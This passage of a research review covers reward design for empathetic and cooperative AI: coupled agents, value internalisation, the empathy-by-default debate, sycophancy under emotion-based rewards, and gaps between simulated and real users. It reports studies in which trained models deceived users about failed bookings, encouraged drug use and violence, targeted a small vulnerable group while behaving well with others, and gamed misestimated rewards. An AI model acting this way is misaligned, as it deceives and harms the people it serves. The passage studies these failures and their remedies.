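This result is less surprising than it sounds. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best choice for a possessor that counts only its own hunger, even if it can observe its partner. The training mostly confirmed that the agents learned the behaviour their rewards favoured.

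A second experiment is more informative because helping could benefit a selfish agent. Two agents move around a field, and either can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other brings food. Each has some reason to keep the other alive, but they learned to help only when coupled. However, an agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training discounts future rewards so heavily that a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value. Agents that needed each other more often, or planned further ahead, might have learned to help without coupling.

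### Inferring hunger from expressions

In those experiments, the simulation gave the agent its partner's true state. The 2025 follow-up removed this information. A fixed network turned each agent's energy level into an "expression", a list of five numbers that the other agent could see. The possessor knew its own energy level and expression, so it could train a decoder to estimate energy level from expression. It then applied this decoder to its partner's expression and used the estimate in place of the partner's true state.

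The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in a version where the possessor has to carry food along a corridor. In the rows that include observation, the possessor receives the decoded estimate.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the partner | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Coupling again had the largest effect, and accurate inference clearly improved results when combined with coupling. An untrained decoder also helped, which Yoshida and Man did not expect. They suggest this may be because energy varies continuously in this version, but they leave the explanation open.

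The method works because both agents use the same network to produce expressions, so what the possessor learns about itself also holds for its partner. People differ more in how they express their feelings. If Ben goes quiet when he is upset and talks cheerfully when he is well, a decoder trained on Ben would classify Anna as well when she says a bright "it's fine", even if she is upset.

### A language model in a repeated dilemma

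The closest experiment with a language model is by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they earn these points (the model's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
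| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, the model gets $3 + 3w$ for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so cooperating is better when the weight $w$ is above 1/3. If the other player defects, the model gets $4w$ for cooperating and $1 + w$ for defecting, so the threshold is again 1/3. In a single round, then, the model should defect if $w$ is below 1/3 and cooperate if it is above 1/3, whatever the other player does.

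Tennant and colleagues trained models with several rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own points ($w = 0$). The "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' points ($w = 1$). A third, which they called "deontological", ignored points and subtracted 3 if the model defected against someone who had cooperated in the previous round. They called the choices "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game, so that the model couldn't just recall what it had read about the game.

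The main opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. The selfish model learned to defect and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate more generally, although its reward didn't require this.

Even a selfish player that looks ahead should cooperate with this opponent, because steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns only 1. The reward for each move counted only that round's points, which may be why the selfish model didn't learn to cooperate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model needs a reward for others' welfare to cooperate in a repeated game.

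In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained models on a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for 500 more. The models became only partly cooperative during training, but in later tests they played much like models trained on moral rewards from the start.

The tests in four other games raise doubts about whether the utilitarian model had learned to maximize the players' joint payoff. It cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the players earn most together by defecting. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always best in the training game.

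The model may even have learned something about the labels. In the new games, cooperating was "action3" and defecting was "action4", so cooperation had the lower number, as it did in training. Swapping the meanings of the two training labels changed the model's behaviour. The trained models also tended to make similar choices in unrelated prompts that used the training labels but had no payoffs.

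The utilitarian reward also has a practical drawback because it requires knowing what both players earned. A conversation with Anna has no point scores, so someone would have to estimate how well she is doing. The deontological reward requires only a record of the other player's last move.

Two papers try other ways of getting language-model agents to cooperate. In *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, Mumcu and a co-author (2026) apply a social weighting when the agents make choices, without retraining them. They report that behaviour in a simulation changed at a predicted threshold. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a teacher model's cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue. Placing the trained model among four untrained teammates raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. A model can apparently learn to cooperate through imitation,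 without a reward for others' welfare.

### Keeping a value after the rewards stop

An agent that helps because someone rewards it for helping may stop when that person leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied this in *Value Internalization* (2024) with another small agent that isn't a language model. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward. A "caregiver" gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, but the agent keeps learning. It still loses reward for each step and no longer gets any for reaching the green square, so it soon stops going there.

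Their solution is a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver leaves, the agent receives the predicted rewards instead:

$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1 - P) R_i$$

$R_e$ is the reward from the environment (here, the penalty for moving), $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the predicted caregiver's reward. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

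The method also worked for helping. In this version, a boulder blocks another agent's path, and the learner has to pick it up and move it. The caregiver rewards the learner when the other agent reaches its goal. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learner stopped helping, while the one with predicted rewards kept helping in newly generated grids.

The evidence for generalisation is limited. Agents trained with one obstacle also did well with five, but that test measured how well they reached their own goal. The helping test used new layouts of the same puzzle, so it can't show whether the agent would help with a different need.

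The predicted rewards also have to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted rewards rose while it reached the goal less often, because it had found a loop that the network wrongly predicted to be rewarding. Even an accurate network reproduces only what the caregiver rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder, the agent would have learned to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone.

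A language model whose training has ended wouldn't lose its behaviour in this way. The problem matters for systems that keep learning after their developers stop supervising them.

### Two safety proposals

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes making other people's welfare the objective itself. He defines kindness as a motivation to maximise the rewards of everyone the model knows of. With his indices tidied up, the objective is

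$$\max \sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} R^j(a_k^j)\right]$$

where $R^j$ is person $j$'s reward function, $a_k^j$ is what that person does at time $k$, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. In a conversation with Anna, the model would write a reply, swap the names of the speakers and predict what it would say in her place. Training would then use the reward it predicts for her to adjust its own reply.

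This relies on the same assumption as Yoshida and Man's decoder, that others resemble the agent. If the model's own rewards come from completing tasks, it might infer that Anna also wants tasks completed and send her job adverts. An assistance game avoids this assumption because the helper starts without knowing the person's goal and learns it from what the person does.

Hewson reports no experiments, and he says current foundation models can't run the method without changes to their architecture. He also says he hasn't worked out how to infer other people's reward functions, which the objective requires. A model trained this way would follow its instructions less closely, so it would need new safeguards.

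Softmax is a San Francisco start-up co-founded by Emmett Shear. Its mission statement from April 2025, *Align to flourish*, argues that alignment by rules or commands fails when the rules, or the people in charge, are wrong. It proposes instead "organic alignment", in which members of a group depend on one another and come to share the goal of the group's flourishing, as cells do in a body.

Softmax trains agents together by reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds. It plans to start with small groups that learn to align with each other, then treat each group as a larger agent and repeat until such agents can align with humans. The mission statement presents this as a hope and reports no results. Softmax's *Writing* lists later essays, including one from April 2026 on teaching AI to "supercooperate", and Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* offers a platform for building multi-agent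 games.

The plan depends on what happens when one side no longer needs the other. In Yoshida and Man's field environment, agents didn't learn to help each other just because each might need rescuing, though the incentive to help was weak. Even if a stronger incentive worked, an AI system that could manage without people would lose that reason to share their goals, so by then it would have to value people's welfare for its own sake.

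### Whether empathy arises by default

Yoshida and Man had to build the coupling in. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that a similar coupling may arise on its own in any agent that learns to predict its own rewards. Such an agent represents situations by their features, and "I am eating" shares many features with "Anna is eating". If the agent has learned to expect reward from the first situation, it may also expect some from the second, so that even a selfish agent places some value on Anna eating.

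Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, objects that further learning would remove the spillover. An agent that predicts reward when Anna eats gets nothing, so it corrects the prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

Here $V$ is the predicted reward, $r$ is the reward that follows, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the prediction for Anna's meal starts at 0.6, the reward is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After five meals the prediction falls to about 0.02. Byrnes compares this with tofu and feta, which look alike and are both food. Someone who likes tofu may have a good first impression of feta, but that impression stops mattering as soon as they taste the feta.

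Byrnes concedes that the spillover may occur briefly, perhaps in a baby who likes hugs and enjoys seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that thoughts about oneself and about others share some brain activity, and that real concern for others may have evolved from this overlap. But he thinks such concern requires a specific mechanism, and that Millidge's reply was vague about what it is.

One of the main replies in the comments on Byrnes's post was that people predict others by simulating them with their own brains, and the simulation brings some of the feelings with it. But another commenter described turning a game around at the last minute, imagining the opponent's dismay, and feeling glee, so an accurate simulation can evidently produce the opposite feeling. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* also makes a case for shared circuits, arguing that people built their models of themselves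 from circuits that had evolved for modelling others, so they feel empathy by default for anyone they see as similar.

The other reply was that kindness usually does benefit the agent, so the agent's prediction that it will is correct and learning has no error to remove. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once their situation changes. The reply he was answering also defends a different kind of concern, because even a selfish agent with $w = 0$ would be kind for as long as kindness benefited it.

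A later post, *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), explains what would make concern last. If only the sight of a large spider is punishing, someone who sees one will learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. For them to stay afraid, their brain must send a real punishment signal at the thought of a spider nearby. The generalisation then happens in the system that produces the reward, and no prediction error corrects it. Coupling works the same way in Yoshida and Man's agents, because the partner's hunger changes the reward itself.

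The objection assumes that the agent keeps learning from real rewards, as brains do. Developers often train a language model against a reward model they have stopped updating, so a spillover in the reward model would remain. But its other errors would remain too, such as the one that sent Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent round in a loop. Millidge and Byrnes argue mainly from neuroscience and everyday examples, which don't show how strong the effect would be in a language model.

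### Looking away

An agent whose reward includes another's welfare has a reason to relieve the other's distress, but if only the distress it notices lowers its reward, it can also protect its reward by not noticing. Suppose Ben loses 0.5 units of reward for each unit of Anna's distress he sees. Her distress is 6, so seeing it lowers his reward by 3. Helping her takes 2 units of reward but ends the distress, which leaves him 1 better off. Going into another room takes only 0.5 and also avoids the loss of 3, which leaves him 2.5 better off.

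A higher weight doesn't solve this. If $w$ is 2, helping is worth $12 - 2 = 10$ and leaving is worth $12 - 0.5 = 11.5$. Leaving is worth 1.5 more at any weight, because both choices end the discomfort and leaving has the smaller penalty.

Byrnes writes that people can escape the discomfort of another's suffering by not thinking about the person, no longer seeing them as a person, deciding that they are an enemy or unimportant, or persuading themselves that the person is fine. He thinks people still pay attention to suffering friends partly because they like to be seen as compassionate and partly because anxiety holds their attention. An artificial agent might lack both that desire and that anxiety.

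One remedy is to base the penalty on the agent's best estimate of Anna's state, even when it can't see her. Ben would then still lose 3 in the other room. But he could reduce the penalty by convincing himself that she had cheered up, so the part of the agent that makes the estimate should get no reward for concluding that she feels better. Yoshida and Man's decoder meets this condition because it is trained only for accuracy. A model trained on a simulated user's emotion score can't avoid the penalty this way either, because the simulator reports the score whether or not the model attends to the user.

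An agent that can't avoid seeing another's distress may still help badly. Byrnes notes that sympathy can lead people to favour relief now over a better outcome later, and to override what someone wants, for example by secretly giving them a drug that would make them happier. Others can also use an agent's sympathy to control it. If Ben's reward depends on how upset Anna seems, she can get him to do things by seeming upset.

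## When the reward favours pleasing over helping

Suppose Anna has been dismissed for mistakes at work. She tells a chatbot that her friend Ben must have told her manager about them, and that she is ending the friendship. She has no evidence, and Ben told nobody. The chatbot could agree that Ben betrayed her, or it could say that losing the job must hurt, whoever told her manager, and ask how she knows it was Ben.

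Agreement comforts her for the evening but leaves her without a friend. The question annoys her, but a few days later she asks Ben, learns that he said nothing, and lets him help with her benefit claim. If her emotion score starts at 40, the two replies might lead to these scores:

| Reply | End of the conversation | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 48 | 30 |
| Gentle correction | 37 | 60 |

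Let $w$ be the weight that the reward gives to the later score:

$$R = (1 - w)\,e_{\text{now}} + w\,e_{\text{later}}$$

Agreement earns $48 - 18w$ and correction earns $37 + 23w$, so correction earns more only if $w$ is above about 0.27. RLVER's reward stops at the end of the conversation, so $w$ is zero. The replies then earn 0.48 and 0.37, and in a group with two of each, GRPO gives agreement an advantage of 1 and correction -1. MICA and RLFF-ESC account for effects further ahead, but only within the conversation, and Anna speaks to Ben after it ends.

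Rewards based on human ratings have a similar weakness. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models learn from such ratings to score agreement highly, and training a language model to maximise those scores makes it agree more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also considers leaving the model unchanged, sampling $N$ replies and keeping the one with the highest reward. If one reply in ten agrees with Anna and agreement always scores highest, this method picks a reply that agrees with her 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen.

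### Simulated users who reward harm

In an early experiment on this problem, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They used KTO, an algorithm that learns from replies labelled good or bad.

In the therapy setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot supported them. In the other settings, users wanted to book a trip with a broken booking tool, were unsure about trying something harmful such as smoking, or asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views.

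Few people who talk to a therapist would reward encouragement to do harm, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the text didn't call anyone gullible. Once a model can tell the two groups apart, harming the small group doesn't lower its reward from the large one, so nothing in the training discourages the harm.

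Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It also improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could make developers think they had solved the problem. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

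Although readable, the reasoning traces were no safeguard either, because they almost always rationalised harmful replies as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to rate harmful responses highly, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiment shows what can happen when a model is trained on such ratings, but not how often real people give them.

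### Training for warmth without a reward

Later work found that a model can become less truthful even without a reward for pleasing anyone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used supervised fine-tuning on five models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions, which call for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an inclusive "we".

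They then tested the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and medicine (MedQA). The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages.)

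The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |

When the user also stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry and agrees.

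Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on school mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. On a broad knowledge test, only the smallest model did worse, by 8.6 points. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Asking the original models to be warm, without further training, also tended to increase errors, but by less and not consistently.

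### A dispute over the cause

Rewriting replies to be cold also makes them direct and concise, which may improve accuracy and hide damage from the fine-tuning itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore added a version trained on the original replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three 8-billion-parameter models. In a fourth version, the tone depended on the topic: direct for facts, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine, and warm for personal troubles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

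| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | All warm | Tone by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Qwen3 | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |

In four of the six rows, training on the original replies did at least as much damage as training on warm ones. For these models, most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning on old chat logs.

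That doesn't answer the question for larger models, which may be harder to damage. Nobody has trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama or GPT-4o on the unaltered replies. General damage from fine-tuning also doesn't obviously explain why the warm models' extra errors rose by more than half when users were sad.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the original finding. They took 4,803 prompts from ten datasets closer to the tests and had GPT-4o answer them either warmly throughout or in a tone that suited the topic. They then used MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Llama scored 50% before training, 27% after training on the warm answers and 42% after training on the mixed ones. The scores were 31%, 22% and 51% for Qwen3, and 68%, 55% and 62% for DeepSeek-R1. Both versions used the same prompts, so the difference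 between them must come from how GPT-4o answered. But on TruthfulQA, the warm version did as well as the mixed one or slightly better.

Shi and colleagues also ran the most direct test of an empathy reward, training Qwen2.5-7B with PERM's code and data but a different judge. The model's score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty on MASK from 26% to 20%. Mathematics and TruthfulQA scores didn't change. They did only one training run and had no comparison run with a neutral reward, so the losses could again come from the training data.

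### Four ways to please without helping

Accuracy tests detect only some of the harm. A reply that pleases Anna can still fail her in at least four ways, and a reward that detects one of these failures may encourage another.

**False agreement.** The chatbot tells Anna that Ben betrayed her. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models on people's well-being, describes this error as confusing support with endorsement. It cites reports of people who grew frightened by their own beliefs while a chatbot kept confirming those beliefs. RLVER's emotion score would reward this reply, especially when the simulated person secretly wants to hear that they are not at fault. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues reran that training, a model became more likely to absolve people who were to blame. A reward that checks the claim against the scenario's facts would catch the error, and a score given a month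 later might too.

**Flattery.** The chatbot says there is no evidence against Ben, then adds that only an exceptional person would have suspected him so quickly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines flattery separately from false agreement because a model can praise someone excessively whether or not the person is right. A fact check would therefore miss it. Praise rose during RLVER training, which suggests that RLVER's score can reward flattery. PERM's bystander score falls when a reply is flattering.

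Some people want flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the users' discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy, and some users valued it as emotional support in difficult times. Others lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery.

**Fostered dependence.** Anna talks to the chatbot every evening, feels better each time, and stops calling her sister. Each conversation may be honest and kind, and any reward based on her mood during it will be high. MICA and CARE come closer to detecting this because they count regaining the ability to act as one of a person's needs. But a judge can mark that need as met when Anna says she will call her sister, whether or not she does. CARE warns that its reward could make a model more persuasive and lead to over-reliance. Detecting dependence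 directly would require tracking the same person over weeks and basing the reward partly on what she does outside the conversations.

**Comfort in place of a referral.** Anna tells a chatbot that she hasn't slept for a week and can't see a reason to go on. It consoles her well but never mentions a crisis line or a doctor. This reply could get a higher emotion score than a referral, because she might feel that a referral was passing her on to someone else. It would probably score higher under PERM too, since PERM's empathy scores concern understanding and feeling understood. CARE could penalise the omission if its rubric writer included a criterion for referral at that turn, but nothing in the reward guarantees that the writer will include one.

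### Scoring truth as well as feeling

One remedy for false agreement is to add a score for truth. PERM's bystander score already includes accuracy, but the judge rates it without a known answer to check the reply against. In Shi and colleagues' run, this score didn't prevent the loss of factual accuracy. A simulated scenario could provide a known answer, because its writer can set the facts in advance, such as that Ben told nobody.

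*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a reward that needs no answer key, based on a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. The model answers the same question many times, and each response also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the predictions suggested. Suppose 60% of the responses say there is no evidence against Ben, but the average prediction was 40%. That answer scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, and agreeing with Anna scores $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$. (The full reward also scores the predictions.)

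The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with enough responses, an honest answer earns a higher reward on average than a sycophantic one. But it notes that this doesn't prove training will make a model honest. Because the method compares a model's answers only with one another, it can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them share.

A different proposal penalises replies that mirror the user's emotion. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests

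$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda \max(0,\ \text{sim} - \tau)$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity in emotional tone between the user's message and the reply, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.3. A similarity of 0.8 would reduce the reward by 0.05. The paper offers these values as a theoretical starting point. The penalty seems badly aimed at false agreement, however, because it depends on tone. A calm sentence blaming Ben could escape it, while a sad sentence acknowledging how much the dismissal hurt could incur it.

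### Waiting for the outcome

In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rate a reply only after seeing a simulation of what happened when the user acted on it. Training on these ratings led to better outcomes for users than training on immediate ratings, both in three tasks where the model acts as a consultant and in experiments with people, and satisfaction stayed high. In the example with Ben, an evaluator who saw only the later scores would prefer the correction by 60 to 30.

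This method suits consultancy because the consequences of a consultation are fairly easy to simulate. The RLHS paper says that complex situations with many stages would need simulations that adapt to the person and the context. A friendship is such a situation. If friends always make up in the simulation, it will reward every suggestion to call Ben, even when he did betray her.

### More kinds of users and judges

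Training with varied simulated people guards against a trick that the model uses on everyone, but Williams and colleagues' experiment with the 2% shows that a model can learn a separate trick for a small group. Training would also have to include people who seem to want agreement but rate a correction higher, so that signs of vulnerability no longer predict that a harmful response will be rewarded.

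Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes. The CARE team used three judges for testing but only one to score replies in training, and adding judges in training would still leave the errors they share. Williams and colleagues gave their filter a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using rejected replies as bad examples, but no version was clearly best. The filters were much better at detecting open encouragement of harm than a nudge away from a booking.

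### Rules for crises

A fixed rule could handle the missing referral. For example, training could give a conversation no reward if the simulated person describes a plan to harm themselves and the model never suggests urgent help, even if the person feels comforted. None of the studies above tested such a rule, and a crude version could make the model refer people who need something else.

Shi and colleagues saw that error in an untrained model. They added an emotional sentence to 100 medical questions, and Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. Accuracy was 42% when the sentence came before the question and 17% when it came after. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects and adds that they are desperate may need the answer as well as a crisis line's number. A crisis rule should therefore require a referral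 without letting it replace the answer, and training should include examples of upset people who aren't in danger.

### Whether kindness and honesty conflict

A common reply is that the problem is bad measurement, because empathy doesn't require agreement. The gentle correction to Anna, for example, acknowledges that she is hurt but still questions her belief about Ben. A test that counts any acknowledgement of feelings as sycophancy would penalise that correction, and training against that test would produce cold models.

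*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. In one example, which resembles Anna's case, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately and wants help with a complaint. The model fails on one scale if it calls the delay deliberate without evidence, and on the other if it ignores the team lead's frustration, exaggerates it, or takes over the decision about sending the complaint. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, and the simulated user responds to what the model writes in ways that keep up the pressure. A language model judges the conversations. On the validation set, its scores matched human ratings at least as well as the human ratings matched one another.

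They tested eight current models. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Seven models rarely failed to acknowledge feelings. When the prompt told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but failures to respond properly to feelings increased. The table shows the rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash under these two prompts and a third that asked for both firmness and warmth.

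| Prompt | Sycophancy (%) | Failure to respond properly to feelings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Firm and warm | 24.9 | 0.9 |

The third prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models that Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on, without increasing failures on the other scale. So these models can be both kinder and more honest than they are by default. Some conflict between kindness and honesty remained, because the accuracy prompt still produced less sycophancy in every model. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the third prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

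Shi and colleagues' training results are less encouraging. Matching tone to topic raised the share of answers in which Llama resisted the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, so the model still gave in more than 90% of the time. Uniform warmth left the share at 3.7%, but did better than matching tone to topic on most measures of empathy.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using the two scales in *FIGS* as such a reward, though they seem suited to it, because a model trained on their judge would learn to score well with the judge. They released the test for evaluation only, and say no training method has yet been established as a fix for sycophancy.

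## Evidence from other tests and from real people

After training, a model may be better at comforting people in general, or only at pleasing the simulator that trained it. Tests tell these apart better the further they are from the training. In order of distance, researchers can use:

- new scenarios with the same simulator, which show whether the model has merely memorised its training conversations
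- a different simulator or judge, which shows whether the gain depends on one language model's preferences
- written tests of emotional understanding, which have their own questions and scoring
- ratings by people, who may not like what a language model likes
- outcomes for real users, such as whether they are less depressed a month later

The table places five reinforcement learning methods for emotional support on this scale. Unless otherwise noted, the results compare each trained model with the untrained one. They include the CARE team's retests of other methods. A dash means no result is known for that step.

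| Method | Same simulator | Different simulator or judge | Written tests | People's ratings | Users' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | Large gain | Mixed | Less than 2 points | Level with MICA | – |
| EmoLLM | Gain | – | – | Better than untrained | – |
| MICA | Large gain | Gain, size varies by judge | 1 to 9 points | Level with RLVER | – |
| PERM | Trained without one | No clear gain | 3 to 7 points | Better than untrained | – |
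| CARE, with RLVER | Large gain | Gain, size varies by judge | 6 to 16 points | Better than RLVER and MICA | – |

Four of the five methods improved results with their own simulator. Researchers have tested four with a different simulator or judge, and four on written tests. People have rated all five, but have compared only EmoLLM and PERM with the untrained model. There are no results on user outcomes for any of the five methods.

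The gains tend to shrink as tests differ more from the training setup. Training raised RLVER's best score by 66 points with its own simulator, but by less than 2 on EQ-Bench 3. Even a change of topic affects the results. In tests by Wang and colleagues, their best model beat OpenAI's o3 by 16.5 points on the Sentient Benchmark but trailed it by 20.9 in everyday chat.

Results also depend on what a method trained for, so a method can pass a supposedly harder test because that test happens to resemble its training. PERM, which trained models on single replies, improved their performance on written tests but not in simulated conversations.

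Most of the people who rated these models read conversations or single replies instead of taking part. *SocialSim* (2025), which trains models on simulated support conversations, came closer to real use by having 30 hired workers chat with the trained models, though these workers may not have been in distress.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Most of this evidence comes from simulated people, so it matters how closely they resemble real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, and GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent for both.

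| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite turns (%) | 15.3 | 49.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Short turns (%) | 29.0 | 1.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Turns expressing uncertainty (%) | 7.3 | 14.6 (GPT-4o) |
| Rate of switching to another approach (%) | 8.4 | 19.1 (GPT-4o) |
| Identifying details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Tasks completed by the chatbot (%) | 63.6 | Up to 77.8 |

The simulated customers shared information more readily than real people did, often giving a name, an email address and an order number in one message. They were also more patient, and when something went wrong they politely suggested trying something else, while people were more likely to call it ridiculous. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the chatbot look more successful than it was with real people.

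For each kind of behaviour, Zhou and colleagues calculate the similarity as

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ is the human one. GPT-4o's politeness gets 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. They average such scores with measures of how well the simulator matches people's task outcomes and ratings. On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0. Different groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7.

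Simulated users were also easier to satisfy. When GPT-5.1 filled in the customers' questionnaire, it overestimated how human-like the chatbot seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done, but too generous about the part that an emotion score tries to measure.

A fixed rule did no better. The benchmark gives a reward of 1 if the database ends in the expected state and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A strictly verifiable reward can therefore fail to measure what users care about.

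Making simulators more realistic has proved hard. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic simulators, and four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants were acting out a task from instructions, and the study measured traits such as politeness by counting words and phrases. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for clinical or open-ended social conversations. The gap could be larger in those conversations, because a person in distress has more reasons to hold back than someone returning a pair of shoes.

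Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, trained a user simulator on 11,066 conversations from Reddit forums such as r/offmychest, keeping the blunt, rude and very short messages that other datasets often leave out. The simulated users vary in nine ways, including how much they resist help, how engaged they are and how much they disclose.

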